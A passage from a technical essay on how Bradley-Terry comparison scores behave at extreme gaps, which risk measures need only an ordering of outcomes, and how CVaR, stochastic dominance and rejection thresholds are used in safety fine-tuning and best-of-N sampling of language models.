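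|---|---|---|
| Recreational vessel | 22.30 | 25.42 |
| Fishing vessel | 11.12 | 9.25 |
| Public vessel | 7.46 | 7.52 |
| Passenger vessel | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Tug, tow, barge or service vessel | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Bulk carrier | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Freighter | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Container ship | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tanker | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 60 | 94 |

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting the model, makes each type's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. Recreational vessels won 65 of their 72 comparisons, and the fit in the first column predicts 65.0. The fit in the second column predicts 66.4 because it uses least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates.

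Both methods produce the same order, but one gives a ratio more than 1.5 times the other's. The experts' direct comparisons can't show which is closer to the truth. Recreational vessels beat tankers in all nine comparisons, which on its own shows only that the ratio is probably at least 2.5. The two sets of fitted strengths predict win rates of 98.4% and 98.9% for this pair, and it would take roughly 1,500 comparisons to tell those rates apart.

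The rest of the information comes from the other seven types. Even if the analyst knew their strengths exactly, the gap between recreational vessels and tankers would have a standard error of about 0.53, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 20 to 170. The real uncertainty is larger because the seven strengths are also estimates.

### Measuring a large gap in small steps

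A natural reply is that nobody has to compare the reactor with the valve directly. The engineers could find four intermediate hazards with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and compare each hazard only with its neighbours. With 200 comparisons for each of the five steps, they should see about 24 upsets per step, enough to measure each gap with a standard error of 0.22. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the whole gap is

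$$\sqrt{5} \times 0.22 \approx 0.49$$

A thousand comparisons would thus measure a gap of 10 to within about 0.5, whereas the same number of direct comparisons would probably give no upper bound on the gap. With the same total number of comparisons, the standard error would rise to 0.71 for ten steps of 1 and 0.78 for two steps of 5. It is smallest with steps of about 2.4, where the higher item wins 92% of the time.

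Small steps also limit the effect of careless mistakes. If judges choose at random in 1% of comparisons, no item can win more than 99.5% of the time, so a direct comparison can't show a gap above 5.3, however dangerous the reactor is. The same mistakes would reduce each step from 2 to 1.96, and the five steps would still add up to 9.8.

Data in Cattelan's review allow a test of this reasoning over a smaller gap. Students in Vienna chose between universities for a semester abroad. Among those with a preference, students chose London over Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris over Stockholm by 203 to 70. Adding the two logistic gaps predicts that students would choose London over Stockholm 85.6% of the time. They did so in 250 of 284 cases, or 88.0%, and the difference is within the range expected from sampling error.

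So a series of small steps can make up for the shortage of upsets when suitable intermediate items exist. Even then, a small error on the score scale becomes a large error in the odds. A 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 11 for the reactor's gap means odds between 8,500 to 1 and 57,000 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the logistic curve is correct all the way from the valve to the reactor.

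### How the extreme depends on the curve

Suppose that each hazard beats its lower neighbour 88.1% of the time, as before, but the true link function is the normal curve. On that curve, a win rate of 88.1% corresponds to a distance of 1.18, so the five steps add up to 5.9. The two curves then predict very different results for hazards further apart:

| Steps between the hazards | Upsets per million, logistic curve | Upsets per million, normal curve |
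|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119,000 | 119,000 |
| 2 | 18,000 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 4 | 340 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.002 |

Under the normal curve, the valve would beat the reactor about twice in a billion comparisons, which is about 24,000 times less often than under the logistic curve. The gap in log-odds is 20 instead of 10. More comparisons between neighbours would not show which figure is right, because both curves fit a win rate of 88.1% exactly.

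Comparisons in the middle of the range seldom help much to distinguish the two curves either. For London and Stockholm, the normal curve predicts a win rate of 86.4%, only 0.8 points from the logistic prediction, while the observed rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. Because the two curves usually agree this closely, the choice between them is unimportant for predicting ordinary contests, but a good fit to those contests doesn't justify trusting either curve at the extremes.

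Risk assessors have long faced this difficulty with toxic substances. They usually test animals at high doses, then use a fitted curve to estimate the risk to people at much lower ones. *Dose-Response Modelling of Paralytic Shellfish Poisoning (PSP) in Humans* fitted logistic and normal curves to the severity of people's symptoms and found no significant difference in fit. Crump and colleagues warn that curves that fit the data equally well can predict widely different risks at low doses. In a model of lung cancer from ceramic fibres, two assumptions about how the fibres cause early cell mutations fitted the rat data similarly well, but at one fibre per millilitre of air, one gave a risk about 100 times smaller than the other.

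More detailed biology did not remove the problem. A model of cancer from formaldehyde drew on 20 years of research, including measurements of cell growth in rats' noses. Later analysts made small changes to the assumed curves for the division or death of precancerous cells, which hardly affected the fit to the data but raised the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Extrapolating to large gaps is like extrapolating to low doses because both depend on a part of the curve with almost no observations.

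A large enough dataset can partly reveal the shape of the curve. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell estimated curves for animal dominance that were almost like a step, while their curves for human games were flatter and allowed more upsets. In a simulation, they used a curve estimated from men's tennis in 2021 and 2022 to bet on matches in the following two years. These bets made a profit, whereas bets based on the Bradley-Terry model did only slightly better than random ones, so the choice of curve can matter even for ordinary predictions. However, the engineers can't use tennis results to estimate how often a judge would rank a worn valve above a cracked reactor.

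The engineers could test the curve on their own hazards by comparing pairs that are two steps apart. In 5,000 such comparisons, they should expect about 90 upsets under the logistic curve and 46 under the normal, a large enough difference to reject one of them. But a third curve could match the better-fitting one at two steps and differ from it at five. To check the curve at five steps, they would have to compare the reactor with the valve directly, tens of thousands of times.

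## Which measures of risk need magnitudes and which need only order

Suppose the chemical plant must choose between two maintenance policies for the coming year. Policy P brings a 5% chance of a serious loss. Policy Q brings a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a 4% chance of a minor loss. Under either policy there is a 95% chance of no loss at all. The engineers rank the outcomes, and an analyst turns the ranking into numbers: 0 for no loss, 1 for minor, 2 for serious and 3 for a catastrophe. The CVaR of the worst 5% of cases is then 2 for P, and for Q it is

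$$\frac{1 \times 3 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 1.4$$

so Q looks safer. A colleague prefers to set the catastrophe at 100 and leaves the other numbers alone. P still gets 2, but Q now gets 20.8. Both analysts put the outcomes in the same order, so the engineers' ranking can't show which of them is right, and their verdicts are opposite. The expected losses reverse in the same way. They are 0.10 for P and 0.07 for Q on the first scale, and 0.10 and 1.04 on the second.

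### Quantiles depend only on order

The quantile at 3% is the smallest loss with at most a 3% chance of being exceeded. For P it is the serious loss, since 5% of outcomes are worse than a minor loss and none are worse than a serious one. For Q it is the minor loss, because only the catastrophe is worse, and it has a 1% chance of happening. The two analysts agree on both answers.

They would agree about any quantile of any list of outcomes. Let $g$ be a change of scale that preserves order, so that $g(x)$ is greater than $g(y)$ exactly when $x$ is greater than $y$. The loss $L$ then exceeds $x$ in the same cases in which $g(L)$ exceeds $g(x)$, and therefore

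$$P(g(L) > g(x)) = P(L > x)$$

The definition of a quantile uses only these probabilities. If the quantile is $q$ on the old scale, it is $g(q)$ on the new one, which is a different number for the same outcome. *Quantiles as minimizers* (2014) calls this surprising for the median, which is also the number with the smallest average distance from the outcomes. An analyst can calculate the median from distances, but it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

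Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, call this property ordinal covariance and credit Chambers with using it in 2009 to characterise quantiles. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) proves that the property alone also characterises Choquet quantiles, which extend quantiles to cases where the probabilities are ambiguous. Given a continuity condition, it is enough to check the property for changes of scale whose graphs consist of two straight lines. Moving the catastrophe from 3 to 100 is one such change, since it leaves values up to 2 alone and stretches the scale above 2 by a factor of 98.

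Quantiles ignore the size of the losses beyond them, so Q looks safer at 3%. At 0.5%, the quantile is the serious loss for P and the catastrophe for Q, so P looks safer. The ranking is enough to compare the policies at each level, but someone has to choose the level, and here that choice determines which policy looks safer.

Some measures fall between quantiles and averages. A Lambda-quantile lets the probability level vary with the size of the loss, so a plant could apply one level to losses below $1 million and another to losses above it. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, determine which changes of scale convert the measure in the same way as the losses. If the level switches at a single loss, every order-preserving change that leaves that loss unchanged does so, and the measure therefore requires the order and one known amount. If the level keeps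 rising or falling as losses grow, no change of scale does.

### Averages depend on the size of the steps

Write $m$, $s$ and $c$ for the values of the minor loss, the serious loss and the catastrophe. Q has the higher CVaR when $(c + 4m)/5$ is greater than $s$, which is the same as

$$c - s > 4(s - m)$$

Q is therefore worse if the step from a serious loss to a catastrophe is more than four times the step from a minor loss to a serious one. The ranking shows only that both steps are positive. The same condition determines which policy has the higher expected loss, because both have a 95% chance of no loss.

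Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, does not change the condition. An interval scale is therefore enough to choose between P and Q, although an insurer setting a premium would still need the losses in dollars. The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores does not affect this choice, provided all the outcomes belong to one connected set of comparisons.

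Bradley-Terry scores also appear to supply the ratio of the two steps. Suppose judges call the catastrophe worse than the serious loss in 73% of comparisons, and the serious loss worse than the minor one in 73%. Both gaps are 1, so the steps look equal and Q looks safer. But if judges perceive harm by ratio, a gap of 1 multiplies the harm by some factor $b$. With the minor loss at 1, the serious loss at $b$ and the catastrophe at $b^2$, the condition becomes

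$$b^2 - b > 4(b - 1), \quad \text{or} \quad b > 4$$

Q is the more dangerous policy if each gap of 1 means more than four times the harm, and win rates alone do not determine that factor.

| Measure | Information about severity it requires | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible outcome | Order | P |
| Quantile | Order | Q at 3%, P at 0.5% |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | Order, including the threshold's place in it | Q if the threshold lies just above the minor loss, P if it lies just above the serious loss |
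| Expected loss | Relative size of the steps | Depends on how bad the catastrophe is |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | Relative size of the steps | Depends on how bad the catastrophe is |

### When order settles the matter

Suppose the engineers find a third policy, R, with a 1% chance of a serious loss and a 4% chance of a minor one. The table shows the chance of each level of loss.

| Outcome | P | Q | R |
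|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Worse than a minor loss | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Worse than a serious loss | 0% | 1% | 0% |

In no row does R have a higher chance than P or Q, and against each of them it has a lower chance in at least one row. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it makes R safer than both on any scale that keeps the order. To see why, set no loss at 0 and write the expected loss as a sum of steps:

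$$E[L] = m\,P(\text{any loss}) + (s - m)\,P(\text{worse than minor}) + (c - s)\,P(\text{worse than serious})$$

Every step is positive, so lowering any of the probabilities lowers the total, whatever the sizes of the steps. R's CVaR is also no worse than P's or Q's, because CVaR averages the worst quantiles and none of R's quantiles is worse than the corresponding quantile of P or Q.

P and Q escape this argument because each has the lower chance in one row. Subtracting P's expected loss from Q's gives

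$$-4\% \times (s - m) + 1\% \times (c - s)$$

which is negative if the catastrophe is only slightly worse than a serious loss and positive if it is far worse. Whenever two policies cross like this, an analyst can make either one look worse by choosing the steps. For a comparison of expected losses, dominance is therefore exactly the case in which the order of the outcomes and their probabilities are enough. It can't help with a safeguard that prevents many ordinary failures at the price of a rare and much worse one, which is the choice between P and Q.

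### The probabilities come from elsewhere

Even dominance requires the probabilities 1%, 4% and 5%. A ranking of the outcomes includes neither these probabilities nor how severe each outcome is. The chance that a judge calls a catastrophe worse than a serious loss is unrelated to the chance that a catastrophe happens.

Developers of language models can estimate the probabilities by sampling. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 64 responses to each test prompt, score them and average the lowest 13 scores to estimate the CVaR of the worst 20%. This works for common failures, but a response that a model gives once in a thousand attempts has only a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples. If it appears once, it makes up one sixty-fourth of the sample, about 16 times its true frequency.

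The same shortage affects training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that standard methods may rarely sample low-reward responses, and proposes sampling them more often so that the language model gets more training on rare failures. More sampling improves the estimate of how often a bad response occurs, but the estimate of its severity still has to come from the score.

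### Training on the tail of classifier scores

Developers have a good reason to look beyond average scores, because the average can improve while the worst responses stay just as harmful. Suppose 95 of a language model's 100 responses have a harm score of −1 and the other five have a score of 10, for an average of −0.45. If the 95 harmless responses improve to −2, the average falls to −1.4, but the CVaR of the worst 5% stays at 10 because the five harmful responses haven't changed. Bradley-Terry scores have no floor, so the average can keep falling like this.

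In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train a language model on its lowest-scoring responses. At each step, the language model writes a batch of responses and a reward model scores them, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At first the algorithm learns from the whole batch, because the language model also needs examples of successful responses. It then gradually drops the better responses until only the lowest-scoring fraction, of a chosen size, remains.

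They applied this to GPT-2, a small language model, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxic language. The rewards came from two ready-made classifiers, one for sentiment and one for toxicity, so they were not Bradley-Terry scores. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, where a higher score means more positive or less toxic text.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary reward training | Risk-averse training |
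|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on toxicity were large compared with the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, since the three runs of each method had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The same classifiers supplied both the rewards and the test scores. The tail in these results also consists of difficult prompts, so the averages don't measure how bad the worst responses to a given prompt were.

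Choosing the worst responses in a batch requires little more than their order, but averaging them requires a scale, and different scales are in use for the same classifier. Chaudhary and colleagues report film-review scores such as −2.99, while Liu and colleagues convert that classifier's output into the probability that a review is positive. If the raw score were the log-odds of that probability, the conversion would preserve order and could still reverse a comparison of tails:

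| Two worst responses | Average raw score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: −1 and −1 | −1.00 | 27% |
| Model B: −4 and 0.5 | −1.75 | 32% |

Model A has the better tail when measured by raw score, and Model B has the better tail when measured by probability. Both scales are legitimate, but neither measures how much damage a hostile review does.

### Training on the tail of Bradley-Terry costs

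The problem arises in full when costs come from a model trained on comparisons, as in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit. The 2026 paper replaces that limit with a requirement based on stochastic dominance. Its algorithm sorts the costs of the trained model's responses and the costs of a reference model's responses, compares them quantile by quantile, and adds up the improvements. The total must reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments.

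Developers can measure risk with a weighted average of quantiles. It is called a spectral risk measure if worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones. Equal weights give the average cost, and spreading all the weight evenly over the worst 10% gives CVaR. The order of the responses is enough to find which response is at each quantile, but averaging the quantiles requires the magnitudes of their costs.

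Changing the scale of costs while preserving their order doesn't affect dominance, but it can affect whether this training requirement is met, because the requirement adds up amounts of cost. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry penalty on harm comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. Noisier annotators would have shrunk the differences between the learned costs, making an improvement of 10 harder to reach. Comparisons also give little information about the size of gaps as large as 10.

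The requirement also counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose the reference model behaves like policy P and the trained model like policy Q. With equal weights, the 4% of cases that change from serious to minor losses add 0.04 to the total. The 1% that change from serious loss to catastrophe don't affect the total, whether the catastrophe is valued at 3 or 100. The paper's guarantee of lower risk applies in full only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training, and their evaluation does subtract them.

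They tested the method on a language model with three billion parameters. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after training with CVaR weights. Counting safe responses requires a cut-off, which comparisons alone don't provide. Five of the seven versions they trained had lower risk than Safe RLHF on the measure that matched each version's weights. The CVaR version improved the worst 10% of costs but had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, as expected, since the method ignores the other 90%.

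### One language model for many levels of risk

Liu and colleagues address a practical problem with CVaR, which is that a developer has to choose the worst fraction before training. They train one language model that takes this fraction, $\alpha$, as an input, so that a medical service could set it low and a creative-writing service could set it high. The training objective is the CVaR of the reward at each level of $\alpha$, averaged over prompts and levels. To compute it, they use a standard formula for rewards $Z$, where lower is worse:

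$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha} E[\max(\eta - Z, 0)] \right\}$$

The number $\eta$ acts as an adjustable boundary of the tail. For policy Q with the catastrophe at 100, the rewards are −100, −1 and 0. Setting $\eta$ to −1 gives the maximum at $\alpha = 5\%$:

$$-1 - \frac{1}{0.05} \times 0.01 \times 99 = -20.8$$

The 99 is the distance from the boundary to the catastrophe, so its assumed severity enters the training signal directly.

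The main experiments used a language model with 70 million parameters and three ready-made scoring models. Liu and colleagues converted the outputs of two of these, the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, to probabilities. They used the raw score from the third, a cost model for harmful responses, with its sign reversed. The table gives the average over the worst 20% of responses, and higher numbers mean safer responses.

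| Language model | Negative harm cost | Negative toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −0.460 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | −0.292 |
| Trained only for the worst 20% | 8.58 | −0.104 |
| One model for all levels, set to 20% | 8.54 | −0.105 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched one trained specifically for the worst 20%, although its training didn't include that level. The toxicity figure is easy to interpret. In the worst fifth of responses, the classifier's average probability of toxicity fell from 46% to about 10%. This is the probability that a label applies, so a plainly rude sentence may score 0.99 while polite advice to take a fatal dose scores close to zero. The harm figures can't be interpreted in a comparable way. A rise from −2.83 to 8.54 is an improvement by the cost model's own standard, but we can't tell from it how many injuries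 the change would prevent.

Liu and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$. They note that other fields also lack a generally accepted procedure and usually rely on regulation or try several values.

### What a CVaR of comparison scores means

When a cost model comes from Bradley-Terry comparisons, its CVaR has a definite meaning. If we subtract the score of a fixed reference answer to a prompt from every other answer's score, the CVaR of the worst 5% is the average log-odds that a judge would call those answers more harmful than the reference. If the CVaR falls by 1, the geometric mean of the odds falls by a factor of 2.7. This is a useful measure of how clearly judges object to a language model's worst answers, but it doesn't measure the average harm those answers do. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, Q has the better CVaR, although its catastrophe may do a thousand times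 as much damage as P's serious loss.

It also matters whether CVaR is calculated for each prompt or over all prompts together, because comparisons within prompts leave one free constant for each prompt. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average the results. Adding 5 to every score on pesticide prompts would change that average but not which language model does best, since every model's average would shift by the same amount. Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs from all prompts before taking quantiles. Adding 5 to the pesticide costs would then push more pesticide answers into the worst 10% and other answers out, which could change which model does best.

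### Evidence from independent judges

The best defence of these methods is that they reduce bad outputs according to judges that had no part in the training. Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, which they had not used to train or select any of their models. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The version trained with CVaR weights won 72.9% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 11.4%. Liu and colleagues had a different language model rate the safety of responses from 0 to 10, and the untrained model never beat their trained one on the harm prompts.

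These results are good evidence that scores can guide a language model away from harmful responses without measuring harm in any absolute unit. They are weaker evidence for concentrating on the tail. Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost, did nearly as well against the starting model, winning 68.1% and losing 11.5%. The direct comparisons with Safe RLHF were much closer:

| Weights on the quantiles | Won against Safe RLHF | Tied | Lost |
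|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Worst 10% only (CVaR) | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially towards the worst | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Rising as a power towards the worst | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The CVaR version's advantage is smaller than the variation between its three training runs, whose win rates had a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The versions with gradually rising weights have a clearer advantage. This pattern fits the argument for giving bad outcomes extra weight, although three runs is a small sample.

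A judge who picks the less harmful of two responses also records only order. Suppose two language models behave like P and Q, and the same 5% of prompts cause trouble for both. Q's response is less harmful on 4% of prompts and more harmful on 1%, so the judge prefers Q four times as often as P. That ratio is the same whether the catastrophe has a value of 3 or 100. Ratings from 0 to 10 can partly reflect severity, but Liu and colleagues reduce them to win rates. They suggest that people could instead score several responses to each prompt and average the worst ones. This would measure the tail directly, if equal differences in the ratings meant equal differences in harm.

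Developers who don't trust the size of the scores can still test for dominance. They can sample responses from the language model before and after training and compare, at every level of cost, the share of responses above that level. If the share has fallen or stayed the same at every level, the trained model is safer on every scale that keeps the cost model's order, assuming this order is right across prompts as well as within them. If the share has fallen at most levels but risen at the very top, the two models are like P and Q, and the developers have to find out how bad the worst responses are.

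## Adding a zero point: is the best option acceptable?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products to combine, and the language model writes four answers, each recommending a mixture that produces poisonous gas. A reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the system sends the first. The ranking may be perfect, because the first mixture may produce the least gas. But scores of −97, −98, −99 and −100 would fit the same comparisons equally well, so the scores give the system no basis for withholding all four answers.

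Developers also use best-of-$N$ sampling to answer users, with a reward model choosing among the $N$ answers. If all of them are bad, the system returns the least bad. Sampling more answers helps when good ones are uncommon but possible. If 1% of the answers to a prompt are acceptable, a sample of 32 contains at least one acceptable answer 28% of the time.

More samples also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every answer to a prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly rates 5% of them as acceptable. A single answer passes 5% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 81% of the time. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that when good answers are very rare, the chance of accepting a bad one rises with $N$, at least until the sample is large enough to regularly contain good answers.

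### Scores centred by convention

Many reward models produce both positive and negative scores, which look like approval and disapproval. Often the zero comes only from a training convention, such as the penalty that pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used this penalty to combine several reward models. One cautious way to combine them is to give each answer the lowest score that any model gives it, but that works only if the models share a zero:

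| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | −5 | −4 |
| Lowest score | −5 | −4 |
| Lowest score after adding 10 to Model 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest score after centring both models | −0.5 | −1 |

Model 2 determines the result in the third row and Model 1 determines it in the fourth, although adding 10 changes none of Model 2's preferences. Centring prevents this change. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for individual answers, such as toxicity ratings, don't need the penalty, because those labels already fix the level of the scores.

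Centring makes the models comparable but doesn't make zero a standard of quality. A rule that accepts every score above zero would typically accept one answer from each pair, even if both explained how to make poison.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the same penalty to a reward model for mathematical solutions and reports a clearer separation between good and bad solutions. In such a model, zero could mark the boundary between correct and incorrect solutions if every training pair contained one of each, because the midpoint of each pair would tend to fall between the two kinds. This meaning would depend on how the developer chose the pairs, and adding pairs of two incorrect solutions would remove it.

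Some methods also standardise the spread of the scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software agents, groups attempts by task and outcome, fits Bradley-Terry scores within each group, and rescales them by the group's mean and standard deviation. After rescaling, a group with scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 looks almost the same as one with scores of 5, 0 and −5. The paper treats the rescaled scores as positions within a group and warns that the fitted scores are not a quality scale shared across tasks.

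### An option to reject everything

Rho and Lee obtain a meaningful zero by letting labelers either choose the best answer to a prompt or reject all the answers. The model treats rejection, called an outside option, as another item with its own utility.

Let $u_i$ be the average utility of answer $i$ and $u_0$ the average utility of rejecting everything. On each occasion, a labeler adds a random error to every utility and picks the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in economics, the choices follow the Plackett-Luce formula:

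$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_0} + \sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The sum runs over the answers. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{u_0}$, and writing $R_i$ for $u_i - u_0$, gives

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

Rejection now has a score of zero. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm leaves

$$R_i = \ln \frac{P(i)}{P(\text{reject})}$$

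Each score is therefore the log-odds that a labeler prefers the answer to rejection, and the choices determine it completely. Suppose 100 labelers judge two answers to one prompt, and another 100 judge two answers to a second prompt:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 60 | 6 |
| Choose B | 10 | 1 |
| Reject both | 30 | 93 |
| Score of A | 0.7 | −2.7 |
| Score of B | −1.1 | −4.5 |

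A wins six times as often as B in both columns, so the gap is 1.8 in both, and we could not tell the two prompts apart from ordinary comparisons. Adding the outside option shows that A is acceptable on the first prompt but not on the second.

The necessary data sometimes exist already. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators removed those cases before training.

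### What the rejection threshold means

A score of zero means that labelers would accept the answer half the time if the only alternative were to reject it. At 0.4, they would accept it 60% of the time. A developer who releases every answer above zero could release one that 40% of labelers would reject, and the labelers who reject it may be the ones who noticed a danger. Requiring 99% acceptance would raise the threshold to 4.6, where rejections are so rare that the score is hard to measure.

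Rho and Lee also let the threshold $u_0$ depend on the prompt, because they expect labelers to demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one. The outside option fixes the constant that ordinary comparisons leave free for each prompt, but it does so by tying every score to the standard that labelers apply to that prompt. A poem and a set of dosage instructions that both score 1 are equally likely to be accepted, but one may be better or safer than the other. If labelers know little about pesticides and accept whatever sounds competent, the threshold for pesticide answers will be too low.

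Another limit comes from the assumption of independent errors. Suppose labelers accept an answer half the time, which gives it a score of zero, and it is then shown beside a near-copy. Anyone who rejects the first will probably reject the second too, so half the labelers still reject both and a quarter choose each copy. Each copy now scores $\ln(0.25/0.5)$, or about −0.7, which puts the original answer below the threshold for acceptability even though its text hasn't changed. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting, but say that similar alternatives would require a richer model of the errors.

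Developers can also shift the zero by accident when they balance their data. Suppose labelers reject both answers in 80% of cases and choose each answer in 10%. A developer who dislikes the imbalance might resample the data until each of the three outcomes makes up a third. If $Q$ is an outcome's original share and $H$ its new share, every answer's score changes by

$$\ln \frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \ln \frac{H(0)}{Q(0)} = \ln \frac{0.333}{0.1} - \ln \frac{0.333}{0.8} = \ln 8$$

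which is 2.1. An answer that labelers would accept only one time in nine now scores zero. Gaps between answers stay the same, so a test of how well the model ranks them would not reveal the error. Rho and Lee advise developers to leave the proportions alone and to treat a high rejection rate as evidence that the language model needs improvement.

### A test with simulated labelers

Rho and Lee tested the method on IMDB film reviews. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1. These scores were treated as the true quality, and anything above zero counted as acceptable. A program simulated the labelers by adding Gumbel noise to the true scores of two continuations and to a score of zero for rejection, then picking the option with the highest result. The noise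 was large enough that even a perfect continuation would beat rejection only 73% of the time. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

With ordinary best-of-$N$ sampling, the average quality of the chosen reviews rose with $N$. But the number of failures, in which the reward model accepted a winner that was actually negative, rose from 104 at $N = 1$ to 210 at $N = 32$.

The remedy is to require a higher score when the winner comes from a larger sample. Rho and Lee first looked for hard prompts by generating 150 continuations for each of 500 prompts. Their statistical test classified a prompt as hard if the reward model scored at most one of the 150 above zero. They then pooled the scores from the hard prompts and chose a threshold $\tau_N$ such that

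$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of these scores at or below $r$. Suppose 0.5% of them are above zero. The best of 16 would exceed zero 7.7% of the time, so the formula raises the threshold until the best of 16 passes only 0.5% of the time. The actual thresholds were 0.60 for 16 continuations and 0.75 for 32.

In the guardrail setting, the system generates 16 continuations and stops if the best one passes the first threshold. Otherwise, it generates 16 more and applies the second threshold to the best of all 32. If that continuation fails too, the system can decline to answer. A faster setting uses the same two batches with a threshold of zero for both.

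| Method | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |
| Two batches, raised thresholds (guardrail) | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

(The paper mentions 1,000 test prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.)

The guardrail reduced failures by 70%. The reduction came from raising the thresholds, since two batches with a threshold of zero produced slightly more failures than ordinary best-of-32. Adding the outside option gave the developers a scale on which to set a threshold, but more than half of the bad winners passed at its natural zero. The stricter thresholds also lowered the share of good winners accepted from 95% to 66%.

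The experiment favours the method because the simulated labelers shared one exact standard of acceptability and their errors followed the distribution that the model assumes. The calibration also relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If the reward model wrongly rates many bad answers to a prompt as acceptable, that prompt does not count as hard, and those mistakes do not raise the threshold.

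### Safety labels as comparisons with a boundary

Developers can also set a zero point by labeling each response separately. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and self-harm. They then judged which of two responses to a prompt was more harmful.

The cost model learned from both kinds of judgement. Let $C_w$ be the cost of the more harmful response and $C_l$ the cost of the other. Let $s$ be +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The penalty for each pair is

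$$\ln(1 + e^{-(C_w - C_l)}) + \ln(1 + e^{-s_w C_w}) + \ln(1 + e^{-s_l C_l})$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The other two have the same form if we imagine a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Calling a response unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and calling it safe means judging it less harmful. The boundary response serves the same purpose as rejection in Rho and Lee's model.

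Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second almost to zero, but raises the third to 4.02 because the safe response now has a cost of 4. So the labels prevent a shift that comparisons alone would allow.

Dai and colleagues needed this zero to train the language model. Their algorithm puts a weight on harm that grows while the average cost is above a limit and shrinks while it is below. They set the limit at 0 in the first of three training rounds and at −3 in the other two. Human labelers judged 53% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.5% after the third round.

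A cost model trained on data from all three rounds put 86% of test responses on the correct side of zero. Later researchers use such boundaries to measure success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats responses as harmful when its own cost model scores them above zero, and *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as harmless when the cost model released by the Safe RLHF team scores it at zero or below. If a boundary is in the wrong place, the measure based on it is also wrong.

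### Can comparisons push a safe response over the line?

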